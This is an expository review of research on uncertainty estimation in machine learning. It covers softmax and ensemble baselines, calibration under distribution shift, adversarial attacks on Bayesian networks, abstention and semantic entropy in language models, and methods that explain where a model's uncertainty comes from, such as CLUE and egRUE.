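The simplest uncertainty score is the probability the network gives its top class, known as softmax confidence. It needs no extra training or computation. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from several research fields on six image collections, using new images from the same source, distorted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and new classes. No published method beat the softmax scores, with or without dropout, across this range.

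The table shows average risk for a small image network on two of the collections. One contains tissue slides, some from a hospital not used in training, and the other contains wildlife photographs, some from new camera locations. The Deep Gamblers method trains the network with an extra output for abstaining.

| Score | Slides, familiar hospitals | Slides, new hospital | Wildlife, familiar cameras | Wildlife, new cameras |
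|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Softmax with dropout | 0.7% | 15.1% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.4% | 21.8% | 10.1% | 8.9% |

Deep Gamblers had the lowest risk on slides from familiar hospitals and the highest on slides from the new one. ConfidNet beat softmax on both sets of slides but had about twice softmax's risk on the wildlife data. A developer who tested these methods only on slides from familiar hospitals would have missed both weaknesses.

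*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly reports that none of the advanced scores consistently beat softmax across a wide range of medical images. It also warns that how well a score detects unfamiliar images is a poor guide to how well it detects errors. A model may classify an unusual scan correctly and a routine one wrongly, so a score that flags every unusual scan can waste a radiologist's time and still miss many errors.

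Some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax because of rounding. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities to exactly 1, so the software can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting a large network's errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

Newer results are mostly similar. Hofman and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet in 2026 and found a single model highly competitive at selective prediction, although some methods beat it. But on images far outside the training data, ensembles and several other methods clearly did better than the single model. Developers may therefore need one score for errors on familiar kinds of images and another for images that do not belong in the system.

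### Calibration and ranking under shift

A hospital needs only a good ranking to defer the riskiest 20% of scans, but it also needs calibration if it acts whenever the model is at least 95% sure, and calibration is harder to preserve when images change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table shows the median expected calibration error across the distortions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

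| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. This works well for undistorted images, but the right constant changes with the distortion. Ensembles performed best under strong distortions, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

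The ranking of methods did not hold for every kind of data. In a test on advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing categories. Temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113, and an ensemble did not reduce it (0.100). In another test, networks trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA were given a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

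Averages can also hide individual failures. Valdenegro-Toro gives pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network's uncertainty is very low for some of these pictures, even though any digit it predicts is wrong.

Uncertainty estimates can still help separate errors from correct predictions when distorted inputs sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 uncertainty methods on increasingly distorted images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level of distortion, but nearly all the methods were about as good as before at ranking errors as more uncertain than correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, ranking deteriorated along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much more varied training images may explain the difference, but they did not test this.

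They also report that calibration held up on ImageNet, but they tested it only on the mildest distortions, for which Ovadia and colleagues had also found low calibration errors in their earlier benchmark.

A model that makes many errors on shifted inputs can be impractical even if its uncertainty score ranks those errors well. If it gets only 250 of 1,000 scans right, a hospital that wants an error rate of at most 5% on the scans the model handles can let it handle no more than 263, even if the score separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. A radiologist has to read the other 737. A threshold chosen on clean images may defer far fewer, and without labels for the new images the hospital won't know that this is too few.

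### Ensembles and larger models

Ensembles did well in these tests, but disagreement among their members may not be the reason. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single, larger networks of similar accuracy. It used the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

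An ensemble's Brier score equals the average of its members' scores minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose a patient has pneumonia and two models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble averages their predictions to 0.5 and its Brier score is also 0.5. This is lower than 0.82 by 0.32, the variance summed over the two classes. Disagreement between the models therefore measures how much averaging lowers the Brier score, whether or not it also measures uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

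One wider network brought much the same benefit as four copies of a small network, with matching Brier scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (0.084) and on a newly collected version of the test set (0.210). The two approaches also tended to improve on the small network for the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76.

Abe and colleagues then asked whether ensembles cope with shift better than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. They plotted performance on shifted images against performance on ordinary ones for 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles followed the same trend as single models, for calibration as well as accuracy. So an ensemble is usually more robust than one of its members, but no more robust than a single model that performs equally well on ordinary images.

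This appears to conflict with the 2019 benchmark, in which doubling a network's width did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortions. But that comparison did not match the wider network to the ensemble's performance on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single model to match an ensemble is not always easy, and still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve performance.

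Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs. Members disagreed more on shifted images, but they were also less certain individually. When the members' average uncertainty was the same, they disagreed almost as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. Disagreement therefore added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

### Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty

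A hospital choosing between collecting more training scans and ordering another test needs two uncertainty measurements that can vary independently. The standard formula splits total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, but in practice these two parts are strongly correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to 12 methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between the parts of 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means they rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

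Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the models get less training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The formulas must be responsible for much of the remaining correlation.

Jaeger and colleagues had found a similar problem. On slides from the new hospital, mutual information gave an average risk of 16.4%, compared with 15.1% for expected entropy, the supposedly aleatoric measure. Mutual information should be especially useful for unfamiliar images, because it is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty.

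This is evidence against the third premise of the argument for explaining uncertainty, that an explanation can show which cause applies. If both numbers are high for nearly the same scans, reporting them will seldom help the hospital choose a remedy.

Combining two different methods is more promising. The Mahalanobis method uses the network's internal representation to measure how far an image lies from the typical training images of each class, so it resembles a measure of data support. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The scores were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, as a measure of purely epistemic uncertainty should be.

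The pair is still far from a reliable diagnostic tool. The Mahalanobis method was best at detecting distorted images, but Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when they made the distortions one level stronger. Most methods' aleatoric estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement. Both datasets were also large enough for training to converge, and the two kinds of uncertainty may separate differently when data are scarce.

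### Groups that benefit less

Abstaining can lower the average error rate and still leave some patients worse served. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models rely on a misleading clue. One contained chest X-rays of patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, and a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. The model then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are most likely to need a diagnosis.

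Such a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube, and the model misses 60 of them. It is generally more confident about these misses than about the 40 it gets right. If the hospital defers the 50 least confident predictions, these might include 35 correct answers and 15 misses. Accuracy would then fall from 40% on all 100 patients to 10% on the remaining 50.

Jones and colleagues observed this kind of decline on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the model had to identify hair colour. On the X-rays and two other datasets, accuracy for the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others, with little overall gain. On the fifth dataset, which consists of pairs of sentences, accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between groups widened. When the system abstained on half the cases, accuracy for the worst group rose from 65% to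 75%, and for the second-worst from 77% to 95%.

Low accuracy was only part of the reason. Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions overall but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group. Abstaining helped every group when the model already had similar accuracy across groups, but training such a model required each example's group label.

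A single risk-coverage curve would show none of this. In the hospital with 1,000 scans, the 40 errors left after deferral could be spread evenly across patients or fall mostly on those without a tube. An explanation showing that the model was using the tube might reveal the problem, but the uncertainty score does not.

### Attacks on predictions and their uncertainty

An attacker can search for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. Some researchers expected Bayesian neural networks to resist this. Such a network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set, and averages the predictions from many draws. In principle, the draws should disagree about strange inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (2021), Pang, Cheng and colleagues reported significantly higher robustness for Bayesian networks.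 However, the attacks they used were designed for an ordinary network, and an attacker who knows that the target is Bayesian can design the attack for it.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. They used four ways of approximating the distribution over parameters, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is widely considered the most accurate but is too slow for large networks. Their strongest attack altered the image for 40 steps to produce a wrong label, then for another 40 to lower the uncertainty score, while keeping the total alteration within the same limit.

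The table shows results for handwritten digits, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses a test set of half unaltered and half attacked images. It gives the accuracy on the images left after rejecting the most uncertain ones, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A nearly perfect detector would score about 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

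| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | not tested |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60.2% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| Parameter-space variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 17.5% |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one. In three of the four, the uncertainty score led the system to reject unaltered images and keep attacked ones. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as close to the worst possible, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo remained somewhat better than random on digits. On pictures of clothing, it fell to 41.3%, worse than random.

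They also found programming errors behind earlier claims of robustness. Two studies had reported 97% accuracy under attack for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The studies' code applied the softmax function twice and averaged gradients instead of attacking the average prediction. Very large scores also made many gradients zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. After corrections, accuracy under the same type of attack was 2.2%. A weak attack can make almost any defence look good, so developers should check that the attack works before crediting the defence.

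In another experiment, the attacker altered only images that belonged to no known class, to make them appear familiar to the system. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy with rejection fell from about 80% to 15% for function-space variational inference, because the system rejected ordinary images before the altered ones. In a hospital, such an attack could send radiologists many routine scans while the system acted on images it should have rejected.

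Explanations can also help attackers. Newen (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, uses explanation methods to design an attack on a network's confidence score. Newen argues that uncertainty should ideally indicate how likely an input is to be adversarial. The tests on Bayesian networks show that existing scores fall far short of that goal when the attacker knows how they work.

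### Explanations as a warning of shift

Feature attributions might give a better warning when the change is natural. Developers often monitor a model's inputs or outputs for distribution shift. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) cites research arguing that changes in explanations can be a more sensitive sign of changed model behaviour than either. In that research, *Explanation Shift* (2025), Carlos Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish attributions for the training data from attributions for new data. If this classifier does better than chance on cases it has not seen, the pattern of attributions has changed.

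Suppose a model computes a risk score as x₁ + x₂, where x₁ depends on age and x₂ on a blood test. The model ignores the patient's postcode. Each feature's attribution is its value minus its average in the training data.

| What changes | Inputs | Risk score and confidence | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients come from one postcode | Change | Same | Same |
| x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1 for every patient | Change | Same | Change |
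| The disease becomes more common among otherwise identical patients | Same | Same | Same |

In the first row, monitoring the inputs raises an alarm over a feature the model does not use, while monitoring the attributions does not. In the second row, the outputs and any uncertainty score calculated from them look normal, but the attributions show that patients are reaching the same risk score for different reasons. The attributions also identify the two features involved, so a developer knows where to look.

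None of the three monitors detects the change in the third row, although the model's risk estimates are now too low. Attributions are calculated from the inputs and the model, so they cannot contain information about a new relationship between patients and disease. An alarm in the second row does not prove that errors have increased, because the relationship may hold just as well for the new patients. The developer still needs some labelled cases to check whether errors have increased.

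The two kinds of signal also suit different decisions. An uncertainty score ranks individual scans, so a hospital can use it to decide which ones to defer. Detecting explanation shift requires a batch of cases and helps with decisions about the whole system, such as whether to pause or retrain it.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested a related use, comparing attributions before and after changes to the model while the data stayed the same. In the clearest of their 45 comparisons, the size of the change in attributions correlated at 0.998 with the size of the change in output. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the correlation averaged 0.81 but varied widely. Comparing attributions could help a developer review an update, but it does not measure reliability either, because a large change in output can be an improvement.

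### Consistency and abstention in language models

Language models need a different kind of score, because the same answer can have many wordings. A model may give Paris as the capital of France every time but vary the wording between "Paris" and "It's Paris". In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method based on semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The software puts the same question to the model several times, groups answers that imply each other, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

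Suppose a model answers ten times in ten different wordings. If all ten mean Paris, the entropy of the wordings is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all released in 2023, so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026. The method's main weakness is that it misses errors a model makes consistently, however strong the model is. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it ten times, semantic entropy is zero. Ensembles have the same problem when all their members have learned the same mistake.

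Checking claims against the training text, as Min and colleagues did, can catch some of these errors.

A model may also guess because its developers reward guessing. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

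They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The rule rewards abstaining at the right time only if the model can estimate p. If it is 80% confident but right half the time, it will keep answering and lose an average of 1 point per question.

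OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on a benchmark that counts only right answers, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The newer model did not abstain at random, which would also have removed about half of its right answers. It got 46% of the questions it answered right, compared with 24% for the older model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding abstention. The newer model's 54% error rate on the questions it chose to answer is also far too high for anyone to rely on those answers without checking them.

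## Experiments that explain where uncertainty comes from

When a system abstains, somebody else has to handle the case, and an uncertainty score doesn't show them where to start. Researchers have therefore built methods that trace a model's uncertainty to particular features of the input. These methods often find features that the uncertainty depends on, but few experiments have checked whether people make fewer mistakes when they use them.

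### A similar input the model would be sure about

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLUE, a method that uses counterfactuals to explain a model's uncertainty. CLUE looks for a new input that is close to the original but about which the model is confident. The differences between the two inputs are the explanation. For a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might return a clean 9 and highlight the pixels that close the loop.

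CLUE needs a second network, an autoencoder, trained on the same kind of data. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, compresses an input into a short list of numbers called a code. The second half, the decoder, turns a code back into a plausible input. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the original input.
2. Decode the code into a new input.
3. Run the classifier on the new input and measure its uncertainty.
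4. Add a penalty for the distance between the new input and the original.
5. Adjust the code slightly to lower this sum, and repeat from step 2 until the sum stops falling, for at most 35 rounds.
6. Show how the final input differs from the original.

In symbols, CLUE minimises

H(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖

where H is the classifier's uncertainty, x₀ is the original input and λ sets the weight of the distance. Suppose the original has an uncertainty of 0.9. One candidate lowers it to 0.2 with a penalty of 0.3, for a sum of 0.5. Another lowers it to 0.05, but with a penalty of 0.8, for a sum of 0.85. CLUE prefers the first.

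Adjusting the pixels directly, without the autoencoder, tends to add faint noise that makes the network confident but leaves the digit looking as ambiguous as before, much like the noise in an adversarial example. Searching over the autoencoder's codes instead keeps the result plausible.

However, the autoencoder introduces its own errors. When Antorán and colleagues used one that was too small, encoding and decoding an ambiguous digit was enough to remove much of the classifier's uncertainty, because the decoder could not reproduce the odd strokes. The explanation then highlighted whatever the autoencoder had lost, whether or not those details had made the classifier uncertain. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem.

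Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE removes real ambiguity by using artificial data whose true ambiguity they could calculate. They trained a generator on each of five datasets, treated it as the true source of the data, and trained classifiers on the data it produced. CLUE achieved the best balance between removing uncertainty and staying close to the original input in both tests on handwritten digits. On the other four datasets, which had between 4 and 23 features, it was the outright best in only two of eight comparisons.

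They also tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be uncertain. Forty machine learning graduate students, in four groups of ten, each answered 18 questions about models that predicted law students' performance or criminal reoffending. Each question showed one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, and the student had to say whether the model would be certain about a third. The groups differed only in where the certain case came from.

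| Source of the "sure" case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| Chosen by another person | 62% |
| Chosen at random | 62% |
| One step along the gradient of the uncertainty | 53% |

The random group is a useful control, much like a group given scrambled explanations. Since CLUE's group did 20 points better, its examples must have contained information about the model. But the students did not have to make any decisions about a law student or a defendant, so the result does not show that CLUE helps people catch a model's mistakes.

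A single counterfactual can also miss other sources of uncertainty in the same input. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of counterfactuals within a fixed distance of the input's latent code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises CLUE's explanations, which is more practical for a developer auditing a model than reading them one by one.

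### Dividing an ensemble's disagreement among the features

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty as the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They run an ordinary feature attribution method on each member, then calculate how much each feature's contribution varies across members and how much the contributions of each pair of features vary together. If each member's contributions add up to its prediction, the entries of the resulting covariance matrix add up to the variance of the predictions.

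Suppose two models use the same two features. Feature 1 contributes 1 in both models, while feature 2 contributes 3 in the first and −1 in the second. The predictions are 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 − 1 = 0, with a mean of 2, so their variance is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. Feature 1's contribution has a variance of 0. Feature 2's contribution has a mean of 1 and differs from it by 2 in each model, so its variance is also 4, and feature 2 accounts for all of the uncertainty. An explanation of the average prediction would hide this, because both features contribute 1 on average.

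The table adds two cases in which the features interact.

| Contributions in model A | Contributions in model B | Predictions | Variance | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and −1 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, the models agree on the answer for opposite reasons. The interaction cancels the two variances, so the prediction has no uncertainty. A heat map can show only one number per feature, and Bley and colleagues got their best results by dropping the interactions. In this case, a map without the interaction would wrongly show two sources of uncertainty.

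To test the explanations, Bley and colleagues took the 100 most uncertain test cases from each of seven datasets. They replaced the features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and plotted how fast the uncertainty fell. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better explanation. The covariance approach averaged 0.269 when used with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Applying the same method directly to the variance averaged 0.288, and the plain gradient of the variance averaged 0.482. So most of the improvement over the gradient came from the better attribution method, and the covariance calculation added a little more.

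Bley and colleagues also created a gap in a model's training data and then filled it. They removed every photograph with eyeglasses from CelebA's training set and trained an ensemble of five networks to classify faces as male or female. The ensemble was right on 97.9% of 30,000 test photographs. After further training on the missing photographs, it was right on 98.2%. In a second run with hats instead of glasses, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%. For each run, they then examined the 100 photographs with the missing item on which uncertainty had fallen most. Before the extra training, the heat maps highlighted the glasses or hats as the main source of uncertainty. Afterwards, they highlighted them much less.

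The method therefore found a real gap. But the researchers had made the gap themselves and already knew which photographs to put back, so the gain of 0.3 points measures the value of those photographs, not of the explanation.

In their other example, Bley and colleagues had not planted the source of uncertainty. In February 2020, a storm pushed German wind power to extreme levels, and an ensemble's forecasts of electricity prices became very uncertain. The strongest interactions were between high renewable output and low demand around midnight. From this, Bley and colleagues identified the difference between demand and renewable supply as a main driver of the uncertainty. An analyst could learn from this finding, but the researchers did not use it to improve the forecasts.

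The electricity model forecasts 24 hourly prices, and the method adds up their variances. That misses any feature that only affects how the hours move together. For example, a feature might leave the uncertainty at noon unchanged but determine whether an unexpected price at noon carries over to 1 p.m. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate attribution for this dependence between hours.

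### egRUE and medical data

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, propose egRUE, which needs neither an ensemble nor a search. They treat the prediction model as two parts. The first reduces a patient's data to a short code, and the second makes a prediction from the code. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a decoder to rebuild the patient's data from the same code.
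2. For each feature, measure the reconstruction error, which is the gap between the real value and the rebuilt one. Large errors suggest that the patient is unlike those in the training data.
3. Use a feature attribution method to find each feature's share of the total importance for the prediction.
4. Multiply each error by that share. The products are the explanation, and their sum is the uncertainty.

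Suppose the reconstruction errors for age, smoking and blood pressure are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and their shares of the importance are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each error by its share gives 0.03, 0.24 and 0.05, which add up to an uncertainty of 0.32. Smoking accounts for three quarters of it. Without weighting by importance, blood pressure would look like the largest source of uncertainty, although the model hardly uses it.

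Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. egRUE attributed 0.48 of the total uncertainty of 0.916 to the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that doctors must know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. Recording the amount is a sensible remedy, but the idea came from the oncologist. The 0.48 means only that the decoder rebuilt this feature badly and that the model relied on it. It might have been just as high if the training data had contained few smokers who were otherwise healthy.

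Reconstruction error resembles a measure of how well the training data cover an input, regardless of their labels. If hundreds of nearly identical scans have conflicting diagnoses, the decoder can still rebuild them well, and egRUE may stay low. Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction error lies between two fixed multiples of egRUE's uncertainty, but their proof assumes that every layer of the network is linear and invertible, and ordinary image networks are neither.

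They tested egRUE on four medical datasets:

| Dataset | Data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, Singapore | Diet, genes and environment | 17,464 people, 1.9% with cancer |
| Colorectal cancer, Singapore | Similar, with genetic risk scores | 20,689 people, 2.6% with cancer |
| OCTMNIST | Retinal scans in four classes | 109,309 images |
| BloodMNIST | Microscope images of eight types of blood cell | 17,092 images |

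The baselines were the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction, dropout, ensembles, Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes, and two methods that estimate how much evidence supports each class (deep evidential classification and posterior networks). Entropy, the simplest of these, was hard to outperform on the two cancer datasets.

| Measure | Lung, egRUE | Lung, entropy | Colorectal, egRUE | Colorectal, entropy |
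|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's loss (higher is better) | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| AUROC for detecting errors (higher is better) | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Average risk over all thresholds (lower is better) | 1.5% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Error rate on confident cases (lower is better) | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

On colorectal cancer, entropy did better than egRUE on two measures, equally well on one and worse on one by a tenth of a point. On lung cancer, egRUE did better on all four measures, but on the first three the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of entropy's results over ten training runs. The paper's headline figures look much better because they compare egRUE with ensembles, which did badly on these data. The largest, a 330% gain in reliability, comes from comparing a correlation of 0.602 with one of −0.262.

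egRUE did better on images. On retinal scans, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.786, compared with 0.757 for ensembles. But the test set also included 618 scans from another source, which egRUE was very good at recognising. It told scans of familiar conditions from that source apart from the originals with an AUROC of 0.961, while no baseline exceeded 0.742. Part of its advantage may therefore come from recognising the source, if the model errs more on those scans. A hospital that changed its scanner might find that egRUE flagged nearly every image, including those the model got right.

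### The clinician study

Wang and colleagues then showed nine blood-cell images to five medical experts. The model was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and wrong with low uncertainty on three. For each image, the experts first saw the model's prediction and uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw egRUE's explanation and said whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence, and why.

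Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. They may well be right, but half of these responses concerned images with misleadingly low scores, and nobody saw the predictions without a score.

The explanations tended to raise confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong ones with high uncertainty. In both categories, the uncertainty score already correctly indicated whether the prediction was right, and the explanation reinforced it. Results were mixed for the wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the harder test. In 4 of 15 responses, the explanation made an expert more confident in a wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the highlighted features matched their own reasons for being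 unsure. A doctor may find it reassuring that a model is uncertain about the same things, even when its answer is wrong.

The study had no control group, and the explanation always came second, so some experts might have changed their minds simply because they looked at the image again. The study also recorded changes in confidence but no final diagnoses, so it cannot show whether the experts would have made fewer mistakes. Its 45 responses were also too few to detect a modest effect.

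### Unsteady explanations

A doctor or developer cannot act on an explanation that points to different features each time the software runs. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the covariance method on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, using eight measures of explanation quality. They used dropout, or a close variant of it, to get varying predictions from a single network, and combined this with several attribution methods.

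Schiller and colleagues first repeated each explanation with different random seeds. On the wine data, three methods that calculate contributions directly from the network ranked the features almost identically each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. The correlation was about 0.12 for LIME and about 0.01 for a version of SHAP based on random sampling. The covariance method counts any variation in a feature's contribution as disagreement between models, so it counts this sampling noise as uncertainty. The researchers expected this and included the two methods to test whether their measures would detect the problem. Most did, but the SHAP version scored best of all the methods on one measure.

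Schiller and colleagues also introduced uncertainty deliberately to test whether the explanations could identify its source. On the wine data, they set one feature at a time to an extreme value, and the three stable methods ranked that feature higher. On the digits, they inverted the colours of small patches, and every method ranked the altered patches lower on average. They are unsure whether the digit result reflects bad explanations or a badly designed test.

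The study's other measures cannot settle the question. A second measure was also meant to capture how reliably uncertainty reaches the explanation, but its scores barely correlated with those from the planted changes. The researchers argue that the two measures capture different aspects of the same property. They did not compare the remaining measures with one another in this way.

Schiller and colleagues checked whether different attribution methods agree about which inputs are easy to explain. On most measures the methods agreed little, with correlations below 0.5. The feature-replacement test that Bley and colleagues relied on showed strong agreement on the wine data (0.82) but almost none on the digits (0.04). Schiller and colleagues note that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean a measure has failed, because the methods work differently. They are more worried that replacing features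 can push an input outside the training data and create new uncertainty. A developer choosing between methods therefore has no single score to rely on.

### Uncertainty as a filter for explanations

Ordinary explanations of predictions are unstable too, and an uncertainty score might show which ones to distrust. When the model is uncertain, software could then withhold the explanation or use more computation to produce it.

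In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) found that higher uncertainty does not always go with less plausible explanations. They trained five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify film reviews, tweets and hate speech, then added noise such as typing errors and masked words. They counted an explanation as plausible if it highlighted the words that human annotators had marked. When the noisy film reviews were included, explanations were less plausible at higher uncertainty, with correlations as strong as −0.38. On tweets, the correlations were positive, meaning that explanations were more plausible at higher uncertainty. Correlations were also positive on hate speech without added noise, ranging from 0.21 to 0.57.

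Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on messy social media posts learn to find the important words even when they are uncertain. Filtering out uncertain predictions on those data would have removed some of the explanations that people found most sensible. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful, because a model may not use the words that people would.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured stability instead and found a much clearer pattern. They used five kinds of model and four datasets with 7 to 16 features each. As they added noise to the inputs, epistemic uncertainty usually rose and the ranking of important features became less stable. The link was weaker on Ecoli, a small protein dataset, and when they shuffled features between cases.

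They then simulated a filter that withholds explanations for the most uncertain half of cases. They called an explanation stable if its ranking of features changed little under noise. The table shows the results for a random forest explained with SHAP. The first column of figures follows from the precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Stable, all explanations | Stable, after withholding half | Share of stable explanations kept |
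|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

On the beans and rice datasets, the filter removed almost every unstable explanation, along with about two fifths of the stable ones. On the wine dataset, a quarter of the remaining explanations were unstable. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to subjective quality ratings, which leave the model about equally uncertain everywhere. With a neural network and LIME, filtering the wine data lowered average stability from 0.747 to 0.725.

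LIME runs the model 5,000 times to explain one prediction, but the filter needs only 50 runs to estimate the network's uncertainty. Withholding half of the explanations therefore cuts the total number of runs to 51% of what it would be without the filter. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more thorough explanation method. They base this on the same link between uncertainty and stability, and they do not show that the slower method gives better explanations in those cases.

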